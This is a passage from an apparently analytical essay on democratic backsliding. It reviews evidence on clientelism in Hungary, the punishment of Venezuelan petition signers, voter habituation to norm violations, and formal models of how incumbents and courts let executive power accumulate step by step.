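Competence still wins votes, however, so a competent candidate who breaks democratic rules can win more support than a less competent one who respects them. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser (2023), in *Direct Replication and Additional Sensitivity and Robustness Analyses for Frederiksen (2022)*, reran the analysis with other statistical methods and reached the same conclusions. In one of their estimates, respondents had a 26 percent chance of being "very unlikely" to support the least competent democratic candidate and a 20 percent chance for the most competent undemocratic one. They used Frederiksen's processed data, so they checked the analysis but not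 the survey itself.

A government's good performance can also make democracy seem less worth defending. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski in which voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad government with a better one. If the current government suits them and any challenger would probably be worse, they expect to have little use for that power. They keep supporting the government while it gradually makes itself harder to vote out.

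### Jobs and subsidies in rural Hungary

A government can also direct benefits to its supporters, which is known as clientelism. In Hungary, Fidesz built its policy for the rural poor around a public works programme. According to *The Consolidation of Authoritarian Rule in Rural Hungary* (Szombati, 2021), the programme employed 223,000 people at its peak in 2016 and still employed 119,000 in January 2019. Mayors had wide discretion over who got the work, and many villages had little other paid work.

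These jobs won votes for Fidesz nationally and for mayors locally, according to Corvinus University's summary of a working paper by the economist Balázs Reizer and co-authors. They compared places on either side of a geographical boundary to try to separate the effect of gratitude from that of pressure, and attributed the extra support to the threat of losing the work.

The political scientists Isabela Mares and Lauren Young have documented how such threats reach voters. Szabó and Reiff (2025), in *Mobilizing Rural Support*, draw on Mares and Young's fieldwork and list mayors, state employees, large local employers and moneylenders among the go-betweens. In May 2014, a month after a parliamentary election, interviewers questioned 1,860 people in 93 small communities in three Hungarian counties. Many people would not admit to having sold a vote or given in to a threat, so the interviewers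 read out a list of events and asked only how many had happened. A random half of respondents heard one extra item, such as having worried that a relative would lose a public works job over a "wrong" vote. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people for whom the extra item was true.

The survey covered two kinds of threat and two kinds of offer, and each had reached between 5 and 7 percent of respondents. The researchers had picked poor villages where they expected to find such practices, so the national figures were probably lower. Threats were more common among people who felt close to a party. Of the respondents who had voted, 96 percent believed that their vote was secret, but anyone can see who turns up at the polling station. It therefore makes sense for a mayor to give jobs to likely supporters and then threaten to take the jobs away if they don't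 vote, so some of a government's most reliable voters may also be the most vulnerable to its threats.

Ballots were not always secret, either. Folsz (2026), in *Civic Mobilization to Defend Electoral Integrity in Hungary*, describes brokers who had voters photograph their ballots, or who followed voters into the booth on the pretext that the voters could not read. Residents of poor villages also spoke of threats involving child protection services. Investigative journalists estimated that Fidesz gained 200,000 to 300,000 votes through bribery and intimidation in earlier elections, in which 5 to 6 million people usually voted.

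Fidesz rewarded whole villages as well as individuals. In July 2019 it launched two programmes for small settlements. One gave housing subsidies to families who met published criteria, and commercial banks decided on the applications. The other paid for roads, clinics and community buildings, and a minister chose the recipients without published criteria. Szabó and Reiff found that the second programme favoured villages where Fidesz had earlier done better than expected. Villages that received money had to put up signs showing the amount and the government's logo.

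Szabó and Reiff then compared villages just inside and outside the eligibility rules, before and after the programmes began. By the local elections in October 2019, eligibility had raised Fidesz's share of the vote by at least 1.7 percentage points. The party gained mainly because more of its supporters and habitual non-voters turned out and opposition voters stayed at home, while few people seem to have changed sides. In a separate study, Szabó found that pre-election payments worked mostly by discouraging people who might have voted against the government.

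### Contracts for loyal businesses

Public contracts bought the loyalty of business owners, who could pay for campaigns and newspapers. The Corruption Research Center Budapest (CRCB, 2022) calculated that 42 politically connected firms won 21 percent of the value of EU-funded contracts from 2011 to 2021, or 12 percent if framework agreements are included. A later CRCB study, reported in Telex's *EU taxpayers may have supported 13 leading oligarchs of Orbán regime* (2025), found that the companies of thirteen people close to the government won EU-funded contracts worth €12.2 billion under Orbán, and that their share of EU money was ten times what it had been before he took office.

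Lőrinc Mészáros, one of the thirteen, had never won a public contract before 2010. According to IntelliNews' *EU taxpayers funnelled up to €5.5bn into Orban's kleptocracy*, his companies won 701 contracts worth €9.5 billion between 2011 and 2023.

The share of this money that was excess profit is harder to estimate. CRCB (2025) assumed that contracts with only one bidder were overpriced and that those with several bidders were not. This is a rough rule, because an honest tender may attract a single bid and colluding firms can submit fake rival bids. The evidence of favouritism is stronger. CRCB (2026) found that the connected companies faced less competition for their contracts than other Hungarian firms did.

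### The Venezuelan signers' list

Ordinary Venezuelans could suffer for opposing Hugo Chávez's government. The government had a lot to give away, because the price of Venezuelan oil rose from about $10 a barrel in 1998 to almost $90 in 2008. From 2003 the state oil company paid for large social programmes, including clinics and subsidised food. During the same period, opponents were collecting signatures for a vote to remove Chávez, using a right created by his own 1999 constitution.

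More than 4.7 million people signed at least one of three petitions. A pro-government legislator, Luis Tascón, published their names online, supposedly so people could check for forged signatures. A billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not." The third petition forced a recall vote in August 2004, which Chávez won with 59 percent. Officials across the public sector then received a program called Maisanta, which showed whether any registered voter had signed the third petition and whether that person took part in several of the government's social programmes.

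In *The Price of Political Opposition*, Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009) used the same database to measure what happened to the signers. They matched about 146,000 voters to official household surveys by birth date, sex and neighbourhood, then compared signers with non-signers before and after the list circulated.

| Signers compared with non-signers | Change by 2005–06 |
|---|---|
| Chance of having a job, all signers | down 1.5 percentage points |
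| Earnings, all signers | down about 5 percent |
| Earnings, signers of the third petition | down about 9 percent |
| Earnings, signers of only the first or second petition | no clear change |
| Chance of working in the public sector, all signers | down 1.7 points, or about a tenth |
| Chance of working informally, all signers | up 2.8 points |

(Hsieh and colleagues give the fall in employment as 1.3 points in the version published in 2011.)

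Other causes, such as a slump in the industries where many signers worked, are unlikely to explain their lost income. Non-signers in those industries suffered no such loss, and the gap between signers and non-signers had been steady for years. The contrast between the petitions is stronger evidence, because only the third was in the program. However, signers of the third petition had already lost about 3 percent of their earnings in 2003–04, so some of the punishment may have begun while the names were only online. In a 2008 survey by the same researchers, 24 percent of people who had changed jobs because of a layoff said they were laid off over their political opinions.

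The study does not measure how many people later kept quiet because of the list. But anyone in a public job could see that people had been punished for using a legal procedure to remove the president. They were punished for the kind of open, collective action that people need between elections.

### Fear of what comes next

A government can win consent without punishing anyone if enough people expect its defeat to hurt them. In 2017 Turkish voters narrowly approved a constitutional change that abolished the post of prime minister and gave the president far more power. Şaşmaz, Yagci and Ziblatt (2022), in *How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances*, ran a survey experiment a week before the first presidential election under the new system, in June 2018. They gave respondents different information about Erdoğan's chances of winning and asked again about the constitutional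 change.

At least 10 percent of voters had what the researchers call "elastic" support, meaning they changed their view of presidential power according to who seemed likely to hold it. Voters on both sides did this, and some opponents of the new system came to like it better when their own candidate's prospects improved.

Support shifted more among people who worried about how the economy would be managed after Erdoğan, and among those who felt socially distant from the other camp. Hostility to the other camp mattered more than economic worry. The experiment therefore supports the idea that fear of a successor's incompetence sustains presidential power, but it gives stronger support to the partisan motives in Svolik's account. It also suggests that leaders like to appear unbeatable because supporters have little reason to fear an overly powerful presidency if they think the other side will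 never hold it.

### Safety in exchange for liberty

Some governments say they can protect people from crime or terrorism only if courts and journalists stop obstructing them. Gratton and Lee, in *Liberty, Security, and Accountability*, model voters who value both liberty and security. In each period, voters choose between a liberal government, which respects the constitution, and an illiberal one, which protects them better in a crisis but restricts their freedom. An illiberal government also controls the news about whether the crisis continues.

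Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of full liberty is worth 1 unit to voters and facing a crisis unprotected does them 5 units of harm. If they look only one year ahead, they will accept an illiberal government whenever they think the chance of a crisis is at least 20 percent. They elect one during a crisis, and it then censors all news about whether the country is in danger. If crises occur in a quarter of all years, voters must now assume a 25 percent risk every year, so they always re-elect the government. With accurate information, they would have dismissed it in the three years out of four without a crisis.

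If crises occur in only a tenth of years, the government cannot stay in office by saying nothing. It has to give voters some information they can believe. It could report danger in every real crisis and in 44 percent of calm years. Voters would then hear of danger in half of all years, and one report in five would be true, which is just enough for them to keep the government.

Voters in the full model look further ahead. They know that an illiberal government will hide things from them, so they demand more security before they elect one. Even so, Gratton and Lee find that under some conditions an illiberal government stays in power forever, although informed voters would remove it. Under others, liberal and illiberal governments alternate, but the illiberal one always stays too long.

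Stronger checks have mixed effects in this model. If they stop a liberal government from dealing with emergencies, voters have more reason to choose a government that ignores the checks. Checks against a complete takeover slow it down, but they also make voters less afraid to take the first step towards one. Gratton and Lee point out that people in established democracies who worry more about physical and economic threats tend to care less about civil rights. This fits the model, but it is only a correlation.

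El Salvador is a striking recent example of such an exchange. By official figures, homicides fell from more than 6,600 in 2015 to 114 in 2024. In May 2021 President Nayib Bukele's party used its legislative majority to replace the judges of the constitutional chamber, and the new judges soon allowed him to seek a second consecutive term. After a wave of gang killings in March 2022, the legislature suspended several constitutional rights, and the police and army then arrested more than 80,000 people. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote. On 31 July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to 3.

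The arrests cannot account for the whole fall in killings. The number had dropped by about half before Bukele took office in 2019, and the remainder fell by roughly two-thirds before the arrests began. But daily life in neighbourhoods that gangs had controlled changed enormously, and Salvadorans could see this without propaganda. Nor did they have to believe that the crisis was continuing. If they thought the emergency powers were keeping the gangs away, calm streets were a reason to keep Bukele. This makes such support more durable than the model implies.

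### What happens when the payments stop

Hungarian inflation passed 25 percent in early 2023, the highest rate in the EU, and the economy hardly grew over the next three years, while the EU withheld billions of euros. Folsz counts economic decline and corruption among the central causes of Orbán's defeat in 2026, and cites survey evidence that anger at abuse and corruption drove the vote against Fidesz more than anything else. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, also calls corruption a primary reason for the party's loss of support. The contracts that had kept business owners loyal turned other voters against the party.

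Support that rested on dependence lasted longer. Messing and Durst (2026), in *The Dependence Paradox*, show that Fidesz did better in 2026 in settlements where more people had only an elementary education, although inflation had hit such places hardest. They attribute this partly to state television and partly to people's fear of losing the local patrons who gave them work, food and credit. In the county where they did fieldwork, the exceptions were typically places where civic groups had survived or local entrepreneurs did not depend on the mayor. (Their figures describe settlements, so they cannot show how any particular group of residents voted.)

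Economic trouble can therefore bring down a government that voters had allowed to weaken the courts for years. But this correction depends on the government performing badly, however much it has weakened the checks on its power. Fidesz had captured the Constitutional Court by 2013 and went on to win three more elections, two of them in good economic times. Weak courts and loyal prosecutors do make corruption easier, and corruption eventually makes performance worse, but in Hungary that took more than a decade. If AI-run institutions served people well while people lost influence over them, the correction might never come.

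A government may also find the money for more benefits before an election, or the economy may fail too late for voters to remove the government. Turkey's official inflation rate exceeded 85 percent in October 2022. Before the May 2023 election, Erdoğan raised the minimum wage sharply and let more than two million people retire early, and he won. His party lost the nationwide local elections ten months later, when the presidency was not at stake. In Venezuela, most of the economy had collapsed by the 2024 presidential election. Tallies that the opposition gathered from most polling stations showed its candidate winning by about two to one, but the electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner.

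## Do people get used to violations of democratic norms?

Voters who put their party, their income or their safety first may dislike a leader's tenth attack on the courts as much as the first. Svolik's model, for example, assumes that voters' dislike of manipulation never changes. But repeated violations might weaken that dislike. That would undermine the reply that a gradual loss leaves time to correct it, because people would stop minding the loss before they corrected it.

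Commentators call this normalization, a word that covers at least four different changes.

| What changes | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Voters assume that the next leader will attack the courts too | Beliefs about how politicians usually behave |
| Judgement | Voters think attacking the courts is less wrong than they used to | The same people's ratings of the same act over several years |
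| Reporting | Journalists and colleagues stop remarking on attacks | The amount of coverage or criticism per violation |
| Copying | Other parties attack the courts when they win | The later conduct of politicians who did not start it |

These changes can happen separately. People in a corrupt town may expect to pay bribes and still resent paying them. A newspaper may drop a story because it is no longer new, even though its readers are just as angry as before.

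Evidence is thinnest on whether journalists report violations less as they get used to them. Researchers would have to compare coverage with a fixed list of violations, and even then a fall in coverage could have other causes. In Hungary, for example, government allies owned hundreds of outlets, so silence there was not evidence that journalists had got used to violations.

### How a partial retreat can raise a leader's support

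Lower expectations can help a leader even if people judge norm violations as harshly as before. In *Reference Points and Democratic Backsliding*, Grillo and Prato model a leader who first decides whether to challenge a democratic norm and then how far to go. Citizens compare the outcome with a reference point, the conduct they have come to expect. The challenge lowers their expectations, so if the leader then partly retreats, they are relieved and some give the leader credit.

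Let u be what a citizen gets from the leader's conduct and r what the citizen expected after the challenge. Citizens support the leader if

u + η(u − r) ≥ 0,

where η is the weight they give to a pleasant or unpleasant surprise.

In an example with invented numbers, a citizen with no preference about the leader's policies loses 1 unit from a full attack on the norm and still loses 0.4 from a partial retreat. Citizens don't know what kind of leader they have, but they believe that five in six leaders who make such a challenge would carry out the full attack, so they expect to lose 0.9. In this example, η is 1, and citizens' policy views range evenly from −2 (strongly against the leader's direction) to 2 (strongly in favour).

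| What the leader does | Harm to the neutral citizen | Surprise | Total | Leader's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respects the norm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 percent |
| Challenges it, then partly retreats | −0.4 | +0.5 | +0.1 | 53 percent |
| Challenges it and goes all the way | −1 | −0.1 | −1.1 | 37 percent |

The neutral citizen is worse off after the retreat than if the leader had respected the norm, but thinks better of the leader. This happens only because citizens care about democracy. If they did not mind the attack, they would not fear it or feel relieved when the leader retreated. Without the surprise, the same retreat would leave the leader with 43 percent. The reward can be large enough to tempt even leaders who would rather leave democracy alone.

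Citizens must also be unsure about the leader. If they knew a retreat was coming, they would expect to lose 0.4 and feel no relief. Grillo and Prato therefore expect the tactic to suit leaders with a personal following and a vague programme. Strong courts can even encourage a leader to challenge democratic norms. They limit the damage from an attack that the leader later abandons, so citizens feel more relief at the retreat.

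Polarization can make challenges followed by retreats less common and full attacks more common, because it leaves fewer people near the point of changing sides. If policy views in the example ran from −4 to 4 and expectations stayed the same, the leader would gain 1.4 points from the retreat instead of 2.8, and lose 6.5 points from a full attack instead of 13. In Svolik's model, polarization only helps the manipulator. Grillo and Prato found a pattern like the one they predicted in 16 Western democracies, but they call this a preliminary check.

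Their case studies give the model mixed support. In August 2019 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, suspended parliament for five weeks. Only 30 percent of the public approved, and Johnson's net approval fell from −7 in late July to −18 in mid-September. The Supreme Court annulled the suspension, Johnson agreed to respect the ruling, and by the end of October his net approval was +2. But by then he had also reached a Brexit deal with the EU, and that, rather than relief about parliament, could explain the recovery.

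In Poland, support for Law and Justice fell from about 40 percent to 35 in September 2016, while parliament was considering a near-total abortion ban. It recovered only to 38 percent after the party dropped the bill. In Turkey, Erdoğan's approval fell between March and April 2019, before the electoral board annulled the Istanbul mayoral vote, and rose after his party accepted defeat in the rerun.

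The model also depends on when people set their reference point. If they kept comparing the leader's conduct with how things were before the challenge, a partial retreat would still feel like a loss.

### Do Americans object less than they used to?

Most repeated surveys on specific violations come from the United States. In *It's Not Just Trump*, Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024) used a question from surveys between 2006 and 2021 about whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. On average, about 11 percent of people whose party did not hold the presidency said yes, compared with about 27 percent of those whose party did. The gap was 10 points when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and almost 27 points when control was divided.

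Americans were mostly more tolerant of violations when their own party held the presidency. Littvay and colleagues also asked about sixteen ways of weakening democratic norms, in August 2020 under Trump and in December 2021 under Joe Biden. Average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 among Democrats. If people had simply grown used to violations, support should have risen in both parties, but Republicans became less tolerant after four years of a president who often broke norms. A notable exception was that they became more willing to accept candidates who reject election results.

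Some of the data look like habituation. The partisan gap over closing Congress widened during both the Obama and the Trump presidencies. Littvay and colleagues think supporters may have grown frustrated with a hostile Congress, or their memories of life under an opposing president may have faded. A third possibility is partisan sorting. Each survey samples different people, so if voters who dislike a Republican president's conduct stop calling themselves Republicans, the remaining Republicans will look more tolerant even though nobody has changed their mind about that conduct.

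Interviewing the same people repeatedly can separate these explanations. For *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) ran weekly surveys from September 2022 to October 2023 and interviewed several thousand respondents more than once. No violation had the support of more than 18.5 percent of the public. They describe opposition as remarkably stable, but support rose by 0.02 to 0.07 percentage points a week, or between 1 and 4 points over the whole period. The trend was weaker when they followed the same individuals, so some of the rise probably reflects changes in who answered the surveys.

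Republican support for putting party loyalty above election rules and the Constitution in a disputed election rose more steadily, and averaged about 20 percent. This resembles the exception in the earlier surveys and is the most likely case of normalization among the public. But Republican leaders had defended this violation more than any other, so their supporters may have been following them rather than getting used to it. The data also cover only one year, starting seven years after Trump entered politics, so they would miss any habituation that had already happened.

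More recent surveys still find most violations unpopular. Pell Center (2026), a research institute at Salve Regina University, found generally low support for them among 2,034 likely voters in May 2026. CCCR (2026), a survey by a University of Wisconsin research centre, found that opposition was the most common response to every policy it covered that erodes democratic rights, including government pressure on media companies to cancel shows. *Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, a survey of more than 8,000 adults in mid-2025, found that 61 percent saw a serious threat to American democracy. Single surveys cannot show a trend, but these make it hard to argue that most Americans have come to accept violations after a decade of them.

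Experts have not obviously lowered their standards either. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has asked experts since 2017 to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* reports that the average rating stayed between 60 and 70 in 23 surveys, fell to 53 in April 2025 and was 54 that September. Its *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* reports that in the September survey, at least 89 percent of experts considered a third Trump term or the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, a serious or extraordinary threat.

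But those acts had not happened yet, and habituation would show first in judgements of violations that keep happening. A stable overall score could also mask a decline, because experts could be lowering their standards as democracy worsens. In Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), experts reported an improvement in July 2026, but conditions may have improved or may only have looked better compared with the low point of 2025.

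### What repeated exposure does in experiments

Sharot and Sunstein (2024) argue in *Why People Fail to Notice Horrors Around Them* that people react less strongly to threats that start small and grow gradually. They applied this idea of habituation to American democracy in a 2025 editorial, summarised in Science Media Centre Spain's *People can habituate to democratic decline* (2025). They propose that people compare events with a country's best historical practice instead of with recent years. In Grillo and Prato's terms, citizens would refuse to let their reference point fall. However, the editorial draws on general evidence about the brain and does not test how people react to repeated violations of democratic norms.

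*Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms* (Clayton, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test, run in October 2020. In each of two sessions a few days apart, about 2,000 Americans read twenty real tweets by Trump. For some participants, ten of these attacked the integrity of elections, while for others those ten broke different presidential norms or were unremarkable.

In the experiment, exposure to norm-breaking tweets did not change people's beliefs about whether presidential candidates usually accept narrow defeats. Anger and anxiety at the tweets fell between sessions, but by less than 0.1 points on a four-point scale. In a final session, people who had already read such tweets reacted to new attacks on elections with about 0.15 points less anger and anxiety. Most of these declines were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The two that remained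 significant were among people who disapproved of Trump, the group most likely to resist him.

The tweets had a clearer effect on trust in elections, which fell by 0.24 standard deviations among people who approved of Trump and rose by 0.11 among those who disapproved. These changes nearly cancelled out in the full sample. Dolan (2023), in *Trump's norm-violating tweets erode support for political inclusiveness and equality*, reports a similar split in a later study, where Trump's supporters became less committed to inclusiveness and equality while his opponents may have become more committed to the rule of law. In both experiments, exposure divided the two groups more than it desensitized people overall. But the 2020 participants had already lived through five years of such messages, so forty more tweets may have had little further effect.

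Tolerance can also rise without repeated violations. *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (Huttunen and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports four British and American experiments in which people were asked to judge honesty either by whether politicians speak sincerely or by whether they get the facts right. People who judged by sincerity were more tolerant of norm violations. Participants were also less tolerant after reading about an invented politician who lied than after reading about one who told the truth. *How Citizens' Experience of Democracy Can Actually Pave the Way* (2025) attributes complacency in Western Europe to a stable past, which gives people a false sense of security. By this account, people underreact because they have seen too few violations, which is nearly the opposite of habituation.

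A Hungarian experiment tried to undo habituation. Orosz, Salamon and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the System*, gave some of their 1,175 participants accounts of how authoritarian rule builds up through small legal changes. Others read about signs that such a regime is weakening, such as defections by insiders. The researchers expected the first text to do more to alert people to authoritarian rhetoric. It had weaker and less consistent effects than the second, which reduced agreement with authoritarian statements and increased moral outrage. They assumed that Hungarians had become habituated and did not measure it, so the result cannot show whether they had. It does suggest that explaining the slow process is not enough to restore people's alarm. (Sequences of violations are a closer match to real erosion, and Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, has tested how their order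 affects voters.)

### Colleagues who fall silent and rivals who copy

Politicians may normalize violations even if the public does not. *Dodging the autocratic bullet*, a study of democracies that came close to failing, identified norm violations by elites as a key cause of backsliding in every case. Druckman (2023), in *How to Study Democratic Backsliding*, cites work by Larry Bartels on Europe and Daniel Hopkins on the United States that found little connection between shifts in public opinion and democratic erosion by leaders. Holliday and colleagues found that Americans whose representative had denied the 2020 election result were no more likely than others to put party loyalty above the Constitution.

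A party can stop objecting to violations of democratic norms because the members who objected leave. Ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump in January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol. Two years later, four of them had retired and four had lost primaries. Their departure made the party quieter, even if none of the eight had got used to such violations. Other Republicans stayed and adapted. Mitch McConnell, the party's leader in the Senate, called Trump "practically and morally responsible" for the attack but still endorsed him for president in 2024. Fear of primary voters explains this at least as well as a change in moral judgement.

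Political rivals may copy a tactic they still condemn. In 2025 Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional districts to win more seats, and California Democrats responded with their own map, which voters approved that November. Yet in September Bright Line Watch had found that respondents from both parties thought it inappropriate to answer one norm violation with another. Experts were split over California's plan, and they expected to rate American democracy lower if only Texas went ahead. This kind of copying is retaliation in a repeated game, and it can happen without anyone becoming less sensitive to norm violations.

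Politicians also change their principles when their interests change. As a senator in 1992, Biden argued against filling a Supreme Court seat just before an election, and in 2016 he supported doing so. Senator Lindsey Graham made the same switch between 2016 and 2020, when a Republican president stood to gain. Both appealed to democratic principle each time. Because leaders' motives are so hard to infer from a single decision, the experiment described in *Use My Words against Me* gives them nearly identical choices and randomly switches which party benefits.

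The broadest evidence of copying is about politicians' language. Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used a language model to classify 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. The share that was severely uncivil rose from about 2.7 percent in 2017 to 5.8 percent in 2021–22. About 87 percent of the increase came from party families becoming more uncivil, and 13 percent came from the growing weight of families that were already uncivil.

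| Party family | Severely uncivil tweets, 2017 | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist and radical right | 10.1 percent | 12.7 percent |
| Radical left | 3.4 percent | 8.8 percent |
| Social democratic | 2.6 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Conservative | 0.9 percent | 4.4 percent |

Mainstream parties narrowed the gap in rudeness with the radical right, possibly by copying it. But the change could also have come from the platform they all used, which rewards aggressive posts, or from ruder newcomers replacing politer members within each party. Insulting an opponent is also a much less serious violation of democratic norms than packing a court.

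A study of military recruits avoids the problem of sorting because roommates were randomly assigned. PsyPost's *Anti-democratic attitudes are highly contagious, new psychology study finds* reports that recruits moved towards their roommates' average view of strongman rule, becoming more favourable if they lived with supporters and more hostile if they lived with opponents. Social influence can therefore spread resistance to strongman rule as easily as tolerance of it.

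### When the public punishes the people who object

Norm-breaking can also persist because others penalise those who object to it. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, models a population of officials and citizens with three strategies. Disruptors break norms, defenders confront the disruptors, and non-punishers let the disruptors off but penalise the defenders for causing conflict. For example, if a leader packs a court and the opposition responds with a boycott, non-punishers blame the opposition for the quarrel. People in the model tend to switch to whichever strategy is doing better.

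Defenders beat disruptors when only those two are present. Once disruptors are rare, however, defenders still spend time and lose popularity by staying vigilant, so non-punishers replace them. Disruptors can then spread again because few people are left to confront them. If the losing strategy in each pairing declines fast enough relative to the growth of the winning one, the swings become more extreme, and nearly everyone follows one strategy for longer and longer periods. In a finite population, a strategy can disappear altogether. If norm-breaking disappears, it returns only if somebody reintroduces it.

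In another version of the model, non-punishers can also spread among disruptors, for example by accommodating them. If that advantage is large enough, non-punishers and disruptors settle into a stable mixture and defenders die out, even though defenders would still beat disruptors in a direct contest.

People in this model never become less sensitive to violations, because the payoffs never change. A long run of unpunished violations is therefore poor evidence that people have got used to them.

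The model is weakest in its account of people who do not punish norm-breakers. Graham and Svolik's experiments show that voters often punish norm-breakers only lightly. Other studies show that uncivil debate lowers political trust and that violent or highly disruptive protest can reduce support for a movement, but they measured reactions to confrontation in general and do not show that the public penalises peaceful protest or lawsuits in defence of democratic norms. Nobody has directly tested whether people who excuse norm-breakers also turn against those who confront them.

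## Why does each successful step make the next one easier?

People can lose the means to respond to violations even if they notice every one and never get used to them. An incumbent who controls the appointment of judges has less to fear from a lawsuit over the next electoral law, and a favourable electoral law gives the incumbent more time in office to appoint judges. Researchers have modelled this accumulation of power with voters, a court or a rival party as the check on the leader.

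### Popular incumbents and desperate ones

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how small steps can add up to a catastrophe before the people it would harm react. In their model, voters value democracy only for the power to replace a government. In the notation of Grillo and colleagues, φ is the chance that the incumbent stays in office when voters want a change. It starts at 0 and rises by a random amount towards 1 in each term that the incumbent subverts democracy; otherwise it stays the same.

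The voters' ideal policy is 0 and the incumbent's is β, between 0 and 1. At each election the challenger shares the voters' ideal with probability γ and is otherwise an extremist at −1. As in Svolik's model, the voters' loss is the squared distance between their ideal and the policy they get. The choice is hard for them when the incumbent has subverted democracy and the challenger is an extremist. The incumbent's policies are better for them, but keeping the incumbent will make it harder for them to change the government later.

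Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.3, half of all challengers share the voters' ideal, and each act of subversion raises φ by 0.2. Voters lose 0.09 under the incumbent and 1 under the extremist, so they are better off by 0.91 this term if they keep the incumbent. The extra subversion makes them less likely to get a good challenger into office later, a loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.009, at each future election. It would take about a hundred elections for those losses to outweigh the gain. Voters therefore choose to keep the incumbent, who can take another step every term.

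An unpopular incumbent subverts democracy for the opposite reason. If β is 0.9, voters lose 0.81 under the incumbent, only 0.19 less than under the extremist. Each step adds 0.081 to their loss per election, so after three elections the added loss exceeds 0.19. This rough calculation leaves out what the challenger might do in office. Voters who look that far ahead will reject this incumbent whoever the challenger is. The incumbent would lose an honest election anyway and can stay in office only by subverting democracy. In a 2021 draft, Luo and Przeworski called the first path "populism" and the second "polarization".

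Democracy is safe when voters find the competing politicians neither very attractive nor very unattractive. Luo and Przeworski add that voters must let a more appealing incumbent gain some security in office. An incumbent whom voters will reject anyway gains nothing by behaving well, so an opposition that refuses to forgive even a small advantage may provoke worse behavior.

Some evidence supports the second path. Democratic Audit's *When authoritarian leaders start feeling insecure, nobody wins* (2016) reports that backsliding was 58 percent more likely after elections in which the opposition did better than before. Burkina Faso's government rewrote the electoral rules after such a result in 2002, and Zimbabwe's government turned to coercion after 2000. But these leaders were already authoritarian, and they may have had more freedom to react this way than an elected leader whose courts still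 work.

### What one more step costs

The same delay can harm voters very little early on and a great deal later. Suppose voters want a new government at both of the next two elections. If φ stays the same, the incumbent survives both with probability φ², so voters get at least one change with probability 1 − φ². The last column of the table assumes that an incumbent who survives the first election uses the next term to take another step, which moves φ to the value in the row below (or from 0.8 to 0.9).

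| φ | Chance of a change at the next election | Chance of at least one change in two elections | The same, if the incumbent takes another step in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

When φ rises from 0 to 0.2, voters' chance of a change over two elections falls by only 4 points. It falls by another 21 points as φ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and by another 39 as φ rises by the same amount again, to 0.8. The drops grow because both elections become less reliable as φ rises, so the second is no longer a good backup if the first fails.

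This makes waiting look reasonable at the start. In the earlier example of growing suspicion, voters began by seeing a 10 percent chance that their leader was an autocrat and became convinced only at the fourth step. If the first three steps had raised φ to 0.8, they would have at best about a one in three chance of removing the leader at the next two elections. Davidson replies that a gradual loss of control leaves time to act, but if the later years offer much less chance of success, this reply is weaker than it seems from the number of years alone.

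The table assumes that the two elections are independent, so an incumbent who escapes defeat in the first may well lose the second. In practice, the same judges and electoral officials often decide both. If they would protect the incumbent each time, a second election adds little to the chance of removal, which is then closer to the figure in the second column. Each step then reduces that chance by about as much early on as later.

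### Why a court may keep saying yes

A court can help an executive accumulate power even if the executive neither controls nor intimidates it. *Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, 2020) models an executive that repeatedly claims new powers and a court that accepts or refuses each claim. If the court accepts a claim, later courts must respect it, so the executive keeps that power even if its next claim is refused. If the court refuses, the executive keeps only the powers it already has and, in the basic model, can never gain more.

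The court wants the executive to have limited power in normal times but more in a war or a natural disaster. It does not know when it will next want the executive to have more power, and refusing a claim to a new power would rule that power out permanently. Howell and colleagues prove that there is always some new claim small enough for the court to accept, even in the calmest year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the court's ideal level of executive authority in calm times is 0.3, and the executive has exactly that. The executive now claims 0.35. The court loses the square of the gap, or 0.0025 a year. If it gives each year nine-tenths of the weight of the year before, its total loss is 0.025. Now suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a terrible emergency next year, in which being able to grant full authority would be worth 8 units to the court. Keeping that option open is worth 0.9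 × 0.01 × 8, or about 0.07. This is more than the court loses by accepting the claim, so it accepts, and it can still refuse the next one.

But the court reasons the same way the following year, with 0.35 as the new fallback. The executive eventually gains full authority in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own strategy. The court foresees this and can only delay it. Even under a milder penalty, where a refusal blocks only claims as large as the one just rejected, the court still accepts some expansion every time. Howell and colleagues cannot prove that full authority always follows under this rule, but it does if the executive is very patient or very impatient.

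Success does not make the court more willing to grant authority, however. In the example, a second step of 0.05 would mean a loss of 0.075 for the court, slightly more than the value of the option, while a step of 0.03 would mean a loss of only 0.039. Howell and colleagues find the same pattern in the equilibrium where the executive always claims as much as the court will accept. An executive who already has a lot of authority can deal with most emergencies, so the court has less reason to grant more. An executive who has gained less may even overtake one who has gained more. In the published version, Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) stress that modest claims create opportunities for larger ones. Each step makes further steps possible, but later steps don't have to be larger.

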